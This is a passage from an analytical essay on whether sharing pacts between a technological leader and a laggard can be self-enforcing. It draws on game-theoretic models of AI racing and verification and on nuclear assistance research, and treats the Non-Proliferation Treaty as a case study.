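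Suppose a leader starts two discoveries ahead, has a 0.4 chance of making another each period, and must deliver one every third period. It can always meet the first two deadlines from its existing lead. It misses the third only if it has discovered nothing in nine periods, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. The risk builds up after that, and if both sides otherwise keep the deal, an honest leader has about an 8 per cent chance of running out before it reaches the milestone.

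| Periods between deliveries (K) | Average change in the gap per delivery | Chance that an honest leader runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 3 | +0.2 | 8% |
| 4 | +0.6 | 1% |

Slower deliveries protect the pact if the leader is unlucky, but they are worth less to the laggard, and they let the gap widen until the leader would rather stop delivering. The schedule therefore has to be slow enough to provide that protection while still keeping a lucky leader close to its rival.

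When a delivery fails to arrive, the laggard usually can't tell whether the leader was unlucky or dishonest, although in the example a miss at either of the first two deadlines must be deliberate. The laggard has to start racing either way, because if it forgave leaders that pleaded bad luck, every leader would plead it. Some honest deals will therefore end in a race that neither side wanted, and Stafford and Trager note that this risk never goes away.

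In computations, scheduled sharing can still enforce itself. It seems to do so when the chance of a discovery and the income from it are both in a middle range, and the chance that any one discovery is the milestone is low enough.

They also argue that hidden discoveries matter less than they might seem to. A leader can usually keep a discovery secret only by not profiting from it. The leader could still move closer to the milestone unseen, but the laggard has already given up the milestone. This argument holds as long as neither side knows where the milestone is. If the leader learned that its next discovery would be the last, the laggard would want to know too, because it would do better to go back to research. By hiding its progress, the leader could keep the laggard in a pact that no longer benefited the laggard.

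In each version, one side cannot see the other's cheating at all, which Stafford and Trager regard as a strong test, but the other side still sees everything. The laggard that can research in secret sees each of the leader's discoveries, and the leader that can hide its discoveries knows that the laggard is idle. If both could cheat unseen, each problem might make the other worse. A leader that suspected secret research would have more reason to stop delivering, and a laggard that expected missed deliveries would have more reason to prepare for a race. The results for both versions are numerical, so they show that such pacts can exist for some values but do not prove how wide the range is.

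Stafford and Trager write in their abstract that these bargains do not need perfect monitoring by either party. In their conclusion they are more cautious, writing that some ability to verify compliance, or at least to detect large-scale cheating, will often be necessary in practice.

### When a breach comes to light late

Most concealment is temporary. Three papers from 2026 study rivals who learn of each other's conduct after a delay. They model mutual restraint, in which both sides slow down or stop and neither shares technology, so only some of their results apply to a sharing pact.

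In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two profit-seeking firms that develop AI models internally and deploy them after a fixed lag. A model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed. Both firms start at the safe pace. If one speeds up, it can build a lead for the whole lag before its rival notices. The rival can then match its speed but can never catch up.

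The lag affects whether the firms can sustain a safe pace only when the danger of going too fast is moderate. If the danger is low, they cannot sustain one at any lag. If it is high, they can do so at every lag, because each firm does better to go slowly whatever its rival does. In the middle range, each firm holds back only because it fears setting off a race, and joint pacing survives only up to a certain lag. Racing together is also an equilibrium in this range at every lag, so a short lag makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

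We can calculate that longest lag when the middle range of risk runs from 0.5 to 1. If the danger is constant once a firm passes the safety threshold, and profits follow one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, the longest lag is 0.09 units of time at a risk of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. The unit is arbitrary, but raising the risk by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, allows a lag about seven times as long. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses the risks of AI models.

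Danger can deter a laggard's secret research in a similar way. It does not deter a leader from withholding a discovery, so a sharing pact is most vulnerable to late detection when the leader cheats. If the laggard learned of a withheld discovery one period late, the effect would be the same as if it needed an extra period to restart its research. In the draft's main example, that is enough to break the pact at every gap. Scheduled deliveries avoid this delay in detection because the laggard sees at once when one is missing.

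### How faster detection can backfire

*Racing to Ruin* gives a case in which quicker detection first destroys cooperation and then restores part of it. In this model, firms stop for good, and both remain at risk of disaster while either continues. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay, and that it also fears the rival may be a type that never stops.

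If each firm is sure that the other is rational, slow detection is the only obstacle. In the paper's illustration, racing forever is an equilibrium when the average detection delay is more than 15 times the average wait for a disaster. When the delay is shorter, the firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium.

Doubt about the rival changes this. The firms might agree to stop at the same time, but each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. Alternatively, one might stop first and hope that the other follows on learning this. Either way, a firm that stops when its rival never does is worse off by 0.44 than if it had kept racing.

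Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop, or odds of 0.09 to 1. The middle columns of the table show the benefit of each course when the rival is willing, multiplied by those odds. A firm will take a course only if this product is at least 0.44. Delays are in multiples of the average time a race would take to end in disaster.

| Average delay | Stop together instead of waiting for proof | Stop first instead of racing on | Result |
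|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.09 | They may stop together or race for ever |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | They race for ever |
| 1/3 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Certain racing is no longer an equilibrium |

With a delay of 4, waiting for proof carries a high risk of disaster, so a firm may as well stop at the agreed moment. With a delay of 1, proof comes soon enough that both firms wait for it, so neither stops. With a delay of one third, a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow quickly. The firms' behavior changes at delays of about 2.3 and 0.56. In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh called transparency double-edged because faster proof can discourage stopping as well as encourage it.

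The recovery is incomplete, since even with instant detection the upper bound on the chance that two willing firms race for ever is 30 per cent at these odds. The starting belief is also extremely pessimistic, and a firm that trusted its rival more would not go through the same sequence.

Only the laggard has to stop in a sharing pact, so the temptation to wait for proof does not carry over. The pact also depends on the laggard being able to restart, which the firms in *Racing to Ruin* cannot do. Doubt about the other side's intentions does carry over. Suppose a laggard two steps behind in the draft's main example is unsure whether the leader will ever share. It can stay out until the leader's next discovery to see whether the leader shares. Compared with racing immediately, the laggard is 2.24 better off if the leader shares and 9.5 worse off if it does not, because the laggard then starts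 the race late and three steps behind. It should try the pact only if it thinks the leader is at least 81 per cent likely to share.

### The time left to respond

Detecting a breach is useful only if the side that kept its word can still respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan argues that inspectors have less and less time to find a secret programme during a mutual pause, because growing computing power cuts the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 5.74 months over two years.

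In Gan's illustration, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and restarts. Successful cheating therefore gains 0.7 over compliance, while being caught in time lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, so a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. To reach that chance, inspectors need a rate of 0.032 findings a month if they have 12 months, or 0.067 if they have 5.74 months.

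Each country also has to agree to pay for the inspections. It gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, which at Gan's assumed price covers at most 0.056 findings a month. That is enough as long as the follower would need at least 6.89 months to catch up, which is true until month 18.9 of the pause. The pause could be sustained until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would not agree to one at all if it cost twice as much. A one-month delay in restarting the leader's research moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 14.8.

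An agreement can also include terms that make it last longer. If it requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, a pause becomes safer and more valuable to both countries. Cheating is then less tempting and both will pay more for monitoring, which moves the limit to month 25.5 in the illustration.

These dates depend on chosen payoffs and costs, and Gan does not present them as forecasts. The lowest level of monitoring that deters a breakout would not reliably prevent one, since a country that tried anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Gan also assumes that passing the frozen leader is itself a decisive gain. In the underlying simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first.

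The leader's threat to restart may also not be believable at first. The illustration assumes lower risks of catastrophe than Gan's simulation produces. With the simulated risks, racing at the start of the pause would be so dangerous that the leader would prefer to keep waiting even after catching its rival cheating. Its threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

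A leader in a sharing pact never stops, so it does not have to restart when it catches the laggard. Growing computing power could still make a laggard's secret research more productive, but the hidden-research version leaves this out because it keeps the chance of a discovery fixed.

Gan's limit on spending applies more directly here, because the parties have to pay for inspections out of what they gain by keeping the pact. In the draft's main example, the leader gains only 0.84 more by keeping the pact than by breaching it. It could pay about 0.07 a period towards monitoring, or 7 per cent of the cost of its research, before it would rather withhold a discovery and race. The laggard could pay about 0.20 a period.

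## When the shared technology helps build the forgone one

A leader that shares reactor technology hopes the laggard will use it to make electricity, not bombs. How realistic this is depends on separability, the extent to which the laggard can use the shared technology without getting closer to the one it has forgone. Radiation therapy for tumours brings a country almost no closer to a nuclear weapon. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel brings it much closer, because the same machines can also make material for a bomb.

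In the basic sharing game, all discoveries lie on one ladder, so the shared technology cannot be separated from the forgone one. The pact can still hold because the gap between the leader and the laggard stays the same. Some overlap between the two technologies even helps enforce the pact, because it keeps the laggard able to race.

### How much overlap a pact can bear

Suppose each delivery earned the laggard its usual income but moved it only nine tenths of a step towards the milestone. In the draft's main example, the gap would start at two and widen by a tenth with each delivery. After six deliveries, or about 15 periods, it would exceed the leader's limit of roughly 2.5, and the leader would do better to stop sharing. Both sides can foresee this at the start, so the pact unravels backward, as instalments of money can. With no overlap at all, the deal would be a payment in kind and would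 hold only where a payment in money would.

Too much overlap can also break the pact. General-purpose tools, such as better software, might make the laggard faster at research than it was before the pact. Suppose that in the example the deliveries would raise the laggard's chance of a discovery from 0.40 to 0.42 a period if it broke the pact. By the race equations, a laggard two steps behind would then get about −1.3 from racing, compared with −2.41 from the pact, so it would break the pact.

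A faster rival is also a greater threat to the leader, so the leader will share even when its lead is larger than before. The pact now fails at a gap of two but holds at gaps of three to six. If the laggard's chance rose to 0.50, only a gap of ten or more would keep it out of the race. Above about 0.51, no gap would be enough, because even a laggard that could never catch up would gain more from its own research than from the deliveries. Close rivals therefore need separable technology more than distant ones do.

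### Technology that frees resources for arms

Technology can strengthen a rival's military even if it reveals nothing about weapons, because a more productive economy can make more of everything, including arms. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model a leader that must decide whether to share this general kind of technology in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*.

In the simplest version, two countries have the same amount of labour. The leader can turn its labour into 1 unit of output, and the laggard can produce less. Each divides its output between arms and consumer goods. If peace holds, each country consumes its own goods. If conflict breaks out, each takes a share of both countries' consumer goods equal to its share of the arms. Before they arm, the leader chooses whether to offer its technology, and the laggard chooses whether to accept.

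The table applies their formulas to the harshest case, in which conflict is certain.

| Laggard's productivity (leader's is 1) | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A laggard with less than a third of the leader's productivity puts all its resources into arms. If it becomes slightly more productive, it makes more arms and adds nothing to the goods in dispute, so the leader loses. Above a third, the laggard also makes consumer goods, and the leader gains when the laggard becomes more productive.

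A transfer that brings the laggard fully level gives the leader a payoff of 0.50. The leader gains from this only if the laggard's productivity is more than one eighth of its own. It would therefore share with a laggard at 0.33 but not with one at 0.1, although sharing in the second case would raise the two countries' combined payoff from 0.77 to 1. Camacho and colleagues describe a country below the one-eighth threshold as being in a low-technology trap, because the leader keeps it behind because it is so far behind already.

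This point rises when the laggard is less able to absorb technology. If the laggard could reach only half the leader's productivity after a transfer, the leader would refuse any laggard that started below about 0.26. If it could reach only a third, the leader would never share. A better chance of peace lowers the point. With an even chance of peace and full absorption, the leader would refuse only laggards that started below about 0.05.

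A sharing pact also has an upper limit on the gap, beyond which the leader stops sharing because a distant laggard can't hurt it much by racing. In this model, the leader refuses to share because a distant laggard would spend its gains on arms. The model has no lower limit, since the laggard gives up nothing in return and so always accepts. It also covers only one period, so it can't include the threats that sustain a pact. If both reasons for not sharing with a distant laggard applied, they would reinforce each other.

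The difficulty would remain even if the technology were perfectly separable. Camacho and colleagues also consider a technology that improves only the production of consumer goods. In that case the leader is always willing to share, but the laggard may refuse. Accepting the technology would make the laggard better at civilian work, so it would arm less, while the leader would arm more to contest the larger output. This can leave the laggard worse off. A laggard might likewise distrust an offer of purely civilian technology if accepting it would draw people and money away from its defence.

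### What patents suggest

Camacho and colleagues tested their predictions on patents that inventors in one country took out in another between 1995 and 2018. They called countries in the top half of the world's patent distribution leaders and those in the bottom half laggards, and used sanctions between two countries as a sign of possible conflict. Their regression, on 62,176 observations, controls for trade agreements, patent treaties, anything specific to the source or destination country in a given year, and anything about the pair of countries that stayed constant over the period.

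Sanctions alone had no clear effect on the number of patents. Where sanctions were in place between a leader and a laggard, however, the flow to the laggard was smaller when the technological distance, measured as the logarithm of the difference between the two countries' patent counts, was greater. The coefficient on distance was −0.096 (standard error 0.018), so doubling the difference in patent counts would go with about 6 per cent fewer patents. The coefficient on the laggard's own patent count, used to measure its capacity to absorb technology, was 0.232 (standard error 0.045), so doubling that count would go with about 17 per cent more.

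The distance result depends partly on which other measures the regression includes. Without the absorption measure, the coefficient was only −0.012 and barely distinguishable from zero. Comparing the top quarter of countries with the bottom quarter gave a coefficient of −0.050, and the effect of absorption was no longer statistically significant.

Patents are also an indirect measure of what the model describes, which is a government choosing to teach a rival. A firm patents an invention abroad to protect it where the firm expects to sell or license it. Camacho and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't separate civilian from dual-use technology. So the results fit the prediction that leaders share less across a wide gap when relations are hostile, but they can't show that fear of rearmament is the cause. They also don't test a bargain in which the laggard promises something in return.

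### Nuclear help and nuclear weapons

Nuclear technology offers a more direct test, because researchers can see who received help and who later built a bomb. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied the least separable kind of help. Kroenig counted a state as receiving "sensitive" assistance if a capable supplier helped it design or build a nuclear weapon, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build a plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Research reactors, power reactors and scientific exchanges did not count. Twelve states met the definition, beginning with China in 1958.

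The data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in that time, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig used a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the risk of an event in a given year. With wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade held constant, sensitive assistance raised the risk of acquiring a weapon by 711 per cent, to about eight times the risk without it. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few cases, and its standard error implies a 95 per cent range from about 2 to 28 times. Domestic industry mattered more, as states above a threshold of steel and electricity production had about 31 times the risk of those below it.

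Israel's programme shows how much a supplier can contribute. In 1958 it consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built a large reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona, handed over a weapon design and trained Israeli scientists. By 1967 Israel had assembled its first weapon. Suppliers can also pass on tacit skill. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational.

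These transfers were not sharing pacts, and some suppliers wanted the recipient to be better armed, as the Soviet Union did when it helped China after a crisis over Taiwan in 1958. But the transfers show what can happen when a leader shares technology close to the forgone one and asks for no restraint. A pact would need to exclude such help or attach strong conditions to it.

Help with peaceful nuclear work is closer to what a pact would offer, and it too seems to carry some risk. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found that states receiving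 technical help related to the nuclear fuel cycle through the International Atomic Energy Agency were more likely to pursue weapons.

Stafford and Trager acknowledge that Fuhrmann's link between civilian nuclear help and more weapons programmes is evidence against the kind of bargain they propose. They point out that Fuhrmann found in the same study that states which promised restraint by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

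*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) disputes the general link between energy programmes and proliferation, even when proliferation includes pursuing weapons as well as acquiring them. It accepts that an energy programme makes a state more capable of building a bomb, but argues that the programme also draws attention to any secret weapons work and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. A sharing pact likewise relies on the laggard having something to lose.

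### States that wanted the bomb anyway

States that want weapons may look for civilian help because it would be useful later. They would then appear in the statistics as states that received help and went on to seek weapons, even if the help had made no difference.

In a hypothetical group of 100 states, ten want nuclear weapons. Eight of those ten obtain civilian nuclear help, and so do 30 of the other 90. Whether or not they get help, half of the states that want weapons start a weapons programme, and none of the others do. Among the 38 states with help, four start a programme, or 10.5 per cent. Among the 62 without help, one does, or 1.6 per cent. Help appears to make a programme more than six times as likely, although it has no effect in this example.

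To reduce this kind of bias, Kroenig paired recipients of sensitive assistance with non-recipients that were similar in wealth, alliances, rivalries and the other measured characteristics. The estimated increase in risk grew from 711 per cent to more than 1,200 per cent. But pairing can only remove measured differences, so it cannot correct for a government's private wish for a bomb.

A second comparison in the same study addresses the problem more directly by including only the 18 states that had a weapons programme, all of which presumably wanted a weapon. Among them, sensitive assistance raised the risk of acquiring one by 338 per cent. This is less than half the original estimate, which suggests that some of the apparent effect came from the recipients' intentions. The remaining effect is still large, though the 95 per cent range runs from just above no effect to about 17 times the risk.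 Enrichment plants and weapon designs probably help states get the bomb. The case against ordinary civilian help is weaker, because a state's motives are more likely to explain who asked for it.

Suppliers also choose whom to help, and their choices can bias the figures in the other direction. In *Supply to Deny* (2020), Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that the prospect of civilian nuclear technology persuaded some states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As Stafford and Trager report, Gibbons found that most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements after India's nuclear explosion in 1974 made the risks of assistance widely known. If the states most determined to build weapons refused those terms and so went without help, comparing recipients with non-recipients would make civilian help look safer than it was.

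Gibbons and the warnings about assistance could both be right, because help can make cheating easier while leading fewer states to try it. Suppose that without help one state in five would try to build the forbidden technology and half of those would succeed, so 10 per cent of all states would get it. If help raised the success rate to 90 per cent, it would still reduce the spread of the technology as long as fewer than 11 per cent of states tried. A leader deciding whether to offer a pact therefore needs to know what the laggard would do without one. Comparing states with and without help shows this only if the two groups would otherwise have behaved alike.

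### Whether safety knowledge separates more easily

A leader might try to share only knowledge that prevents accidents or unauthorised use. The best-known nuclear example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from using a weapon without the right code. The United States told the Soviet Union about these locks in the early 1960s because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries.

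Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) finds that whether the United States shared safety technology with nuclear rivals depended largely on how complex the technology was. A simple lock is easy to separate from the weapon because a rival can build its own once it knows the general idea. Later safety systems are more closely tied to the weapon's design. Specialists from the two countries have to work together to transfer them, and either side may give away secrets about its weapons even though the purpose is safety.

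According to Ding, contact between the two countries' technical experts can make such exchanges possible, because it builds trust before either government has to take a risk. Such contact is easy to lose. The United States and China jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026, but unofficially.

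RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns, based on the history of the locks, that U.S. help in making Chinese AI safer might also help make it more capable. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and cooperate on risk management procedures or incident reporting. These are easier to separate from the underlying technology, but they are probably worth less to a laggard deciding whether to give up a race.

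Safety knowledge is also of little use for enforcing a pact. The leader benefits when the laggard has fewer accidents, so it has reason to share this knowledge even if the laggard breaks the pact. The laggard knows this, so a threat to withhold the knowledge will do little to deter it.

Giving the knowledge away can even undermine a pact based on other technology. Suppose the leader in the draft's main example passed on safety methods that would halve the harm it expects from the laggard's failures in a race. An open race would then be worth about 1.4 more to the leader, which exceeds the 0.84 by which it prefers the pact at a gap of two. It would stop sharing, and no other gap would sustain the pact either. The resulting race would be safer than one without the safety methods, but it would still cause more failures than the pact.

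## The Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of the bargain

Stafford and Trager present the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a working example of the bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union initially wanted only a ban, but the countries they asked to sign it turned it into a trade of civilian nuclear technology for restraint.

### From a ban to a trade

The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft treaty in 1965. Shaker's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), a history by a member of Egypt's delegation to the talks, traces the first two articles to plans for a nuclear force that NATO members would share. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons. By the end of 1966 the two governments had agreed to forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons to any state that didn't already have them.

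Non-nuclear states asked for something in return from the start. In 1965 the UN General Assembly set five principles for the treaty, one of which called for an acceptable balance between the obligations of the nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Many governments thought the superpowers' draft would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. Some of the objectors had real leverage. According to Stafford and Trager, the objectors included several countries that American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building nuclear weapons within a decade.

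The trade entered the text mainly through Article IV, on peaceful uses, which grew stronger in stages.

| Draft | What Article IV offered on exchange |
|---|---|
| August 1967 | A right to take part in exchanges of information |
| January 1968 | The same right, now naming scientific and technological information |
| May 1968 | A duty to facilitate exchanges, now including equipment and materials |

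Mexico proposed the first change. Nigeria pressed for the duty, arguing that a right to take part in an exchange means little if nobody has to offer anything. The United States at first saw no need for such a duty. Italy asked for an assured supply of nuclear fuel and equipment because it had little energy of its own and was building power stations that ran on enriched uranium, which only the five nuclear-weapon states then produced. India, Pakistan and Tanzania were among the countries that supported Italy's request. The words "equipment" and "materials" partly met this request.

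Some countries still wanted more, and at a conference of non-nuclear states later in 1968, they asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to consider setting up a fund of nuclear material for peaceful use.

### What each side promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Under Article II, every other member agrees not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them.

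Under Article III, the non-nuclear members accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. Shaker lists accountancy, containment and surveillance as the system's three main features. The state keeps records of its material, seals and barriers reveal whether anyone has moved it, and cameras watch it between visits. Inspectors also review the designs of plants and check the records against what they find. Because the system tracks material, it can easily miss a team that works out a weapon's design on paper.

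Article III also bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear state unless the material comes under safeguards.

Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members "in a position to do so" must also help develop peaceful uses, especially in members without nuclear weapons. The article sets no quantity, price or schedule, so a member that thinks it has received too little cannot point to a missed delivery.

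Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline. A draft resolution commending the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly in 1968 stated that disarmament measures should follow as soon as possible.

A member can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

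### What the United States intended

Dane Swango (2014), whom Stafford and Trager answer in their case study, denies that the treaty traded technology for restraint. Swango argues that the United States did not commit itself to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons when it ratified the treaty, and that it was willing to share nuclear technology with some states outside it. The dispute mixes three questions that each need their own evidence: what the drafters intended, what the joining states demanded, and what keeps members in.

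Swango has a good case about the drafters' intentions. The superpowers began with a ban, and the United States resisted the duty to facilitate exchange before accepting it. American officials also described that duty differently to different audiences. In May 1968 the American representative told the General Assembly that it was "a commitment to action by nuclear Powers". Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a Senate committee that members would have to cooperate only as far as they were able, and that reciprocity might affect how much they did. The Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 15 on 13 March 1969, according to *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), an article written before the treaty took effect and put online much later.

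The evidence on the joiners' demands favours Stafford and Trager. In their proposals, Mexico, Nigeria and Italy bargained over the terms of exchange, and the final text gave them part of what they wanted. Swango accepts that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies said they could not join a discriminatory system without getting something in return. Both accounts can be true, because a party may reluctantly agree to concessions it had not planned to make.

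The negotiating record can't settle what keeps members in the treaty, because whether a pact is self-enforcing doesn't depend on what its signatories intended. The help given to outsiders is the more serious objection. Suppose a state would gain 5 from civilian help and lose 3 from the restrictions of membership. The help gives it enough reason to join only if staying out would lower its chance of getting that help by more than 60 percentage points. The United States supplied fuel for India's reactors at Tarapur in the 1970s although India never signed, so in the early years staying out may have lowered some states' chances only slightly. The difference grew after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, as most major suppliers began to require non-proliferation commitments. The treaty may therefore have become more of a bargain after it took effect.

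### How far the treaty fits the model

Stafford and Trager treat civilian nuclear technology as the ordinary discoveries and the bomb as the milestone. The two overlap, much of the knowledge is secret, and an accident in one country can harm others. They also see the Goldilocks effect in the negotiations. The nuclear powers made concessions because several states might soon build a bomb, and most non-nuclear states accepted because they were not too close to having one.

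But the leaders had reached the milestone long before 1968. Stafford and Trager call this a simplified version of their model, in which the leader makes its breakthrough immediately. Taken literally, the model would end a sharing pact on its first day, because once the leader reaches the milestone, the laggard cannot race and the leader has no further reason to share. The nuclear bargain can last because a sixth state would still gain from building a bomb, and the other five would still worry if it did. A laggard can therefore threaten to build one even though it can no longer be first.

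For example, suppose a state could build a bomb in T years by spending 2 a year, and would then gain 3 a year from having it. The supplier of civilian technology would lose 2.5 a year once the state had the bomb. Each unit of help lowers the supplier's payoff by 1 and raises the state's by 1, and the state loses the help as soon as it starts building. With a discount factor of 0.95, the state will not build the bomb if it gets at least 5 × 0.95^T − 2 a year in help. The supplier will give at most 2.5 × 0.95^T a year.

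| Years needed to build a bomb | Least help the state needs | Most help the supplier will give | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.38 | No deal |
| 5 | 1.87 | 1.93 | Deal |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.50 | Deal |
| 20 | None | 0.90 | State stays out unpaid |

As in the sharing model, no deal can satisfy states very close to a bomb. Israel, which already had a weapon, and India both stayed outside the treaty. For states far from a bomb, there is no gap at which the supplier breaks the deal and a race follows, because a state 20 years away would not build one anyway. The threat also never expires, because a state that remains ten years from a bomb faces the same choice every year, with no last period from which cooperation could unravel. However, the deal would collapse if the civilian help cut the time needed to build a bomb from ten years to four.

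The model has one leader, but nuclear technology had several suppliers, and each could win a sale by asking for less restraint than the others. The export rule in Article III limits that competition. Having several suppliers also meant that laggards could respond to a broken promise by turning to another supplier, an option the model leaves out. In 1978 the United States passed a law that required its nuclear partners to renegotiate their agreements and restricted exports of the most sensitive technology. Shaker thought such restrictions hard to reconcile with Article IV. Western European countries and Japan were already looking for other sources of enriched uranium, by building their own plants or buying from the Soviet Union. No member left the treaty over the law.

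The treaty's enforcement is far from a grim trigger. The treaty has so many members that a supplier can hardly cut off all of them because one cheats, and one dissatisfied recipient is unlikely to start a general race for nuclear weapons. Punishment has to target a particular state, and other governments have to agree that the state deserves it.

Sharing by suppliers also differs from sharing in the model, with no rule of one discovery for another to keep the gap constant. A country that learns to build a reactor keeps the knowledge, but one that buys enriched fuel needs another delivery later, which the supplier can refuse. Shaker notes that a government keeping open the option of a bomb would probably choose reactors that run on natural uranium, which is easier to obtain. Supplying fuel is therefore closer to providing a benefit in instalments than to a sharing pact. It depends less on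 the laggard's ability to resume a race at full strength than on the supplier's continuing wish to prevent a new nuclear state.

In Article VI, the leaders also made a promise that points towards giving up the milestone technology altogether. The model has no such promise, and its winner keeps the advantage for good. Non-nuclear members have few ways to enforce Article VI. To stop cooperating, they would have to reject inspections or leave the treaty, which would expose them to their neighbours as well as to the nuclear powers. In 1995 they could have kept some leverage by extending the treaty only for a fixed period, which would have left its future in question, but they made it permanent.

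Finally, the treaty relies on the IAEA to check compliance, whereas in the basic model each side sees everything the other does. A laggard that would never admit its rival's inspectors can admit those of an international agency. The agency can report a breach but cannot punish it. Article III requires inspections only in non-nuclear states, and no inspector measures whether the leaders have shared enough.

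### Other reasons for restraint

In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the following decade, but today only nine do. The difference does not measure the treaty's effect, because the forecast may have been wrong and the technology offered in exchange for restraint was only one of several things that might have held states back.

A state protected by an ally may not need its own bomb. Stafford and Trager include security guarantees among what non-nuclear states received. The Security Council adopted a resolution on such guarantees in June 1968, alongside the treaty but outside its text. Guarantees can more easily explain why West Germany and Italy stayed in the treaty than why Sweden did, since Sweden had explored building a bomb and belonged to no alliance.

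In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008), Daniel Verdier models the regime as a contract with different terms for different states. States that can give up the bomb easily accept a common treaty. Those that find it harder need separate inducements or threats, and some would take so much to bring in that the great powers leave them out. On this account, civilian technology might be enough for the first group, while the states closest to a bomb might have refrained from building one for other reasons. That would weaken the treaty as evidence for sharing pacts, which are meant to restrain serious rivals.

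Sanctions may have prevented more proliferation than their record suggests. Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions stops states that depend on the United States from starting a weapons programme, so the sanctions actually imposed fall mostly on states that had little to lose. Suppose 20 states want a bomb and the threat deters 16. The other four go ahead and suffer sanctions, and one of them gives up. Counting only the states that were sanctioned, the policy worked in one case out of four, but it stopped 17 of the 20 states that wanted a bomb.

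In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the treaty as cooperation between the superpowers, in which each would restrain its own allies and clients as long as the other did the same. The early negotiations fit this account well, because the superpowers settled the question of NATO before they offered the non-nuclear states much in exchange. The account does not explain why the superpowers then improved the offer, unless pressure alone was too burdensome or would not have reached states outside both blocs.

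These explanations differ in what should happen when circumstances change.

| Main reason for restraint | What should weaken it |
|---|---|
| Civilian technology | Suppliers stop delivering, or deliver equally to outsiders |
| Security guarantees | A state loses confidence in its ally |
| Sanctions | A state becomes less dependent on those who would impose them |
| Joint great-power pressure | The great powers stop punishing each other's friends |

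The best evidence would come from cases in which only one of these things changed, but such cases are rare. Stafford and Trager suggest that civilian help was an important reason for Ukraine's restraint, but Ukraine received security assurances and money as well as reactor fuel when it agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s as American troops were leaving. The United States then threatened both the alliance and the financing of a nuclear power station, and South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975. This sequence suggests that South Korea started the programme because it feared for its security, but not which threat was decisive in stopping it.

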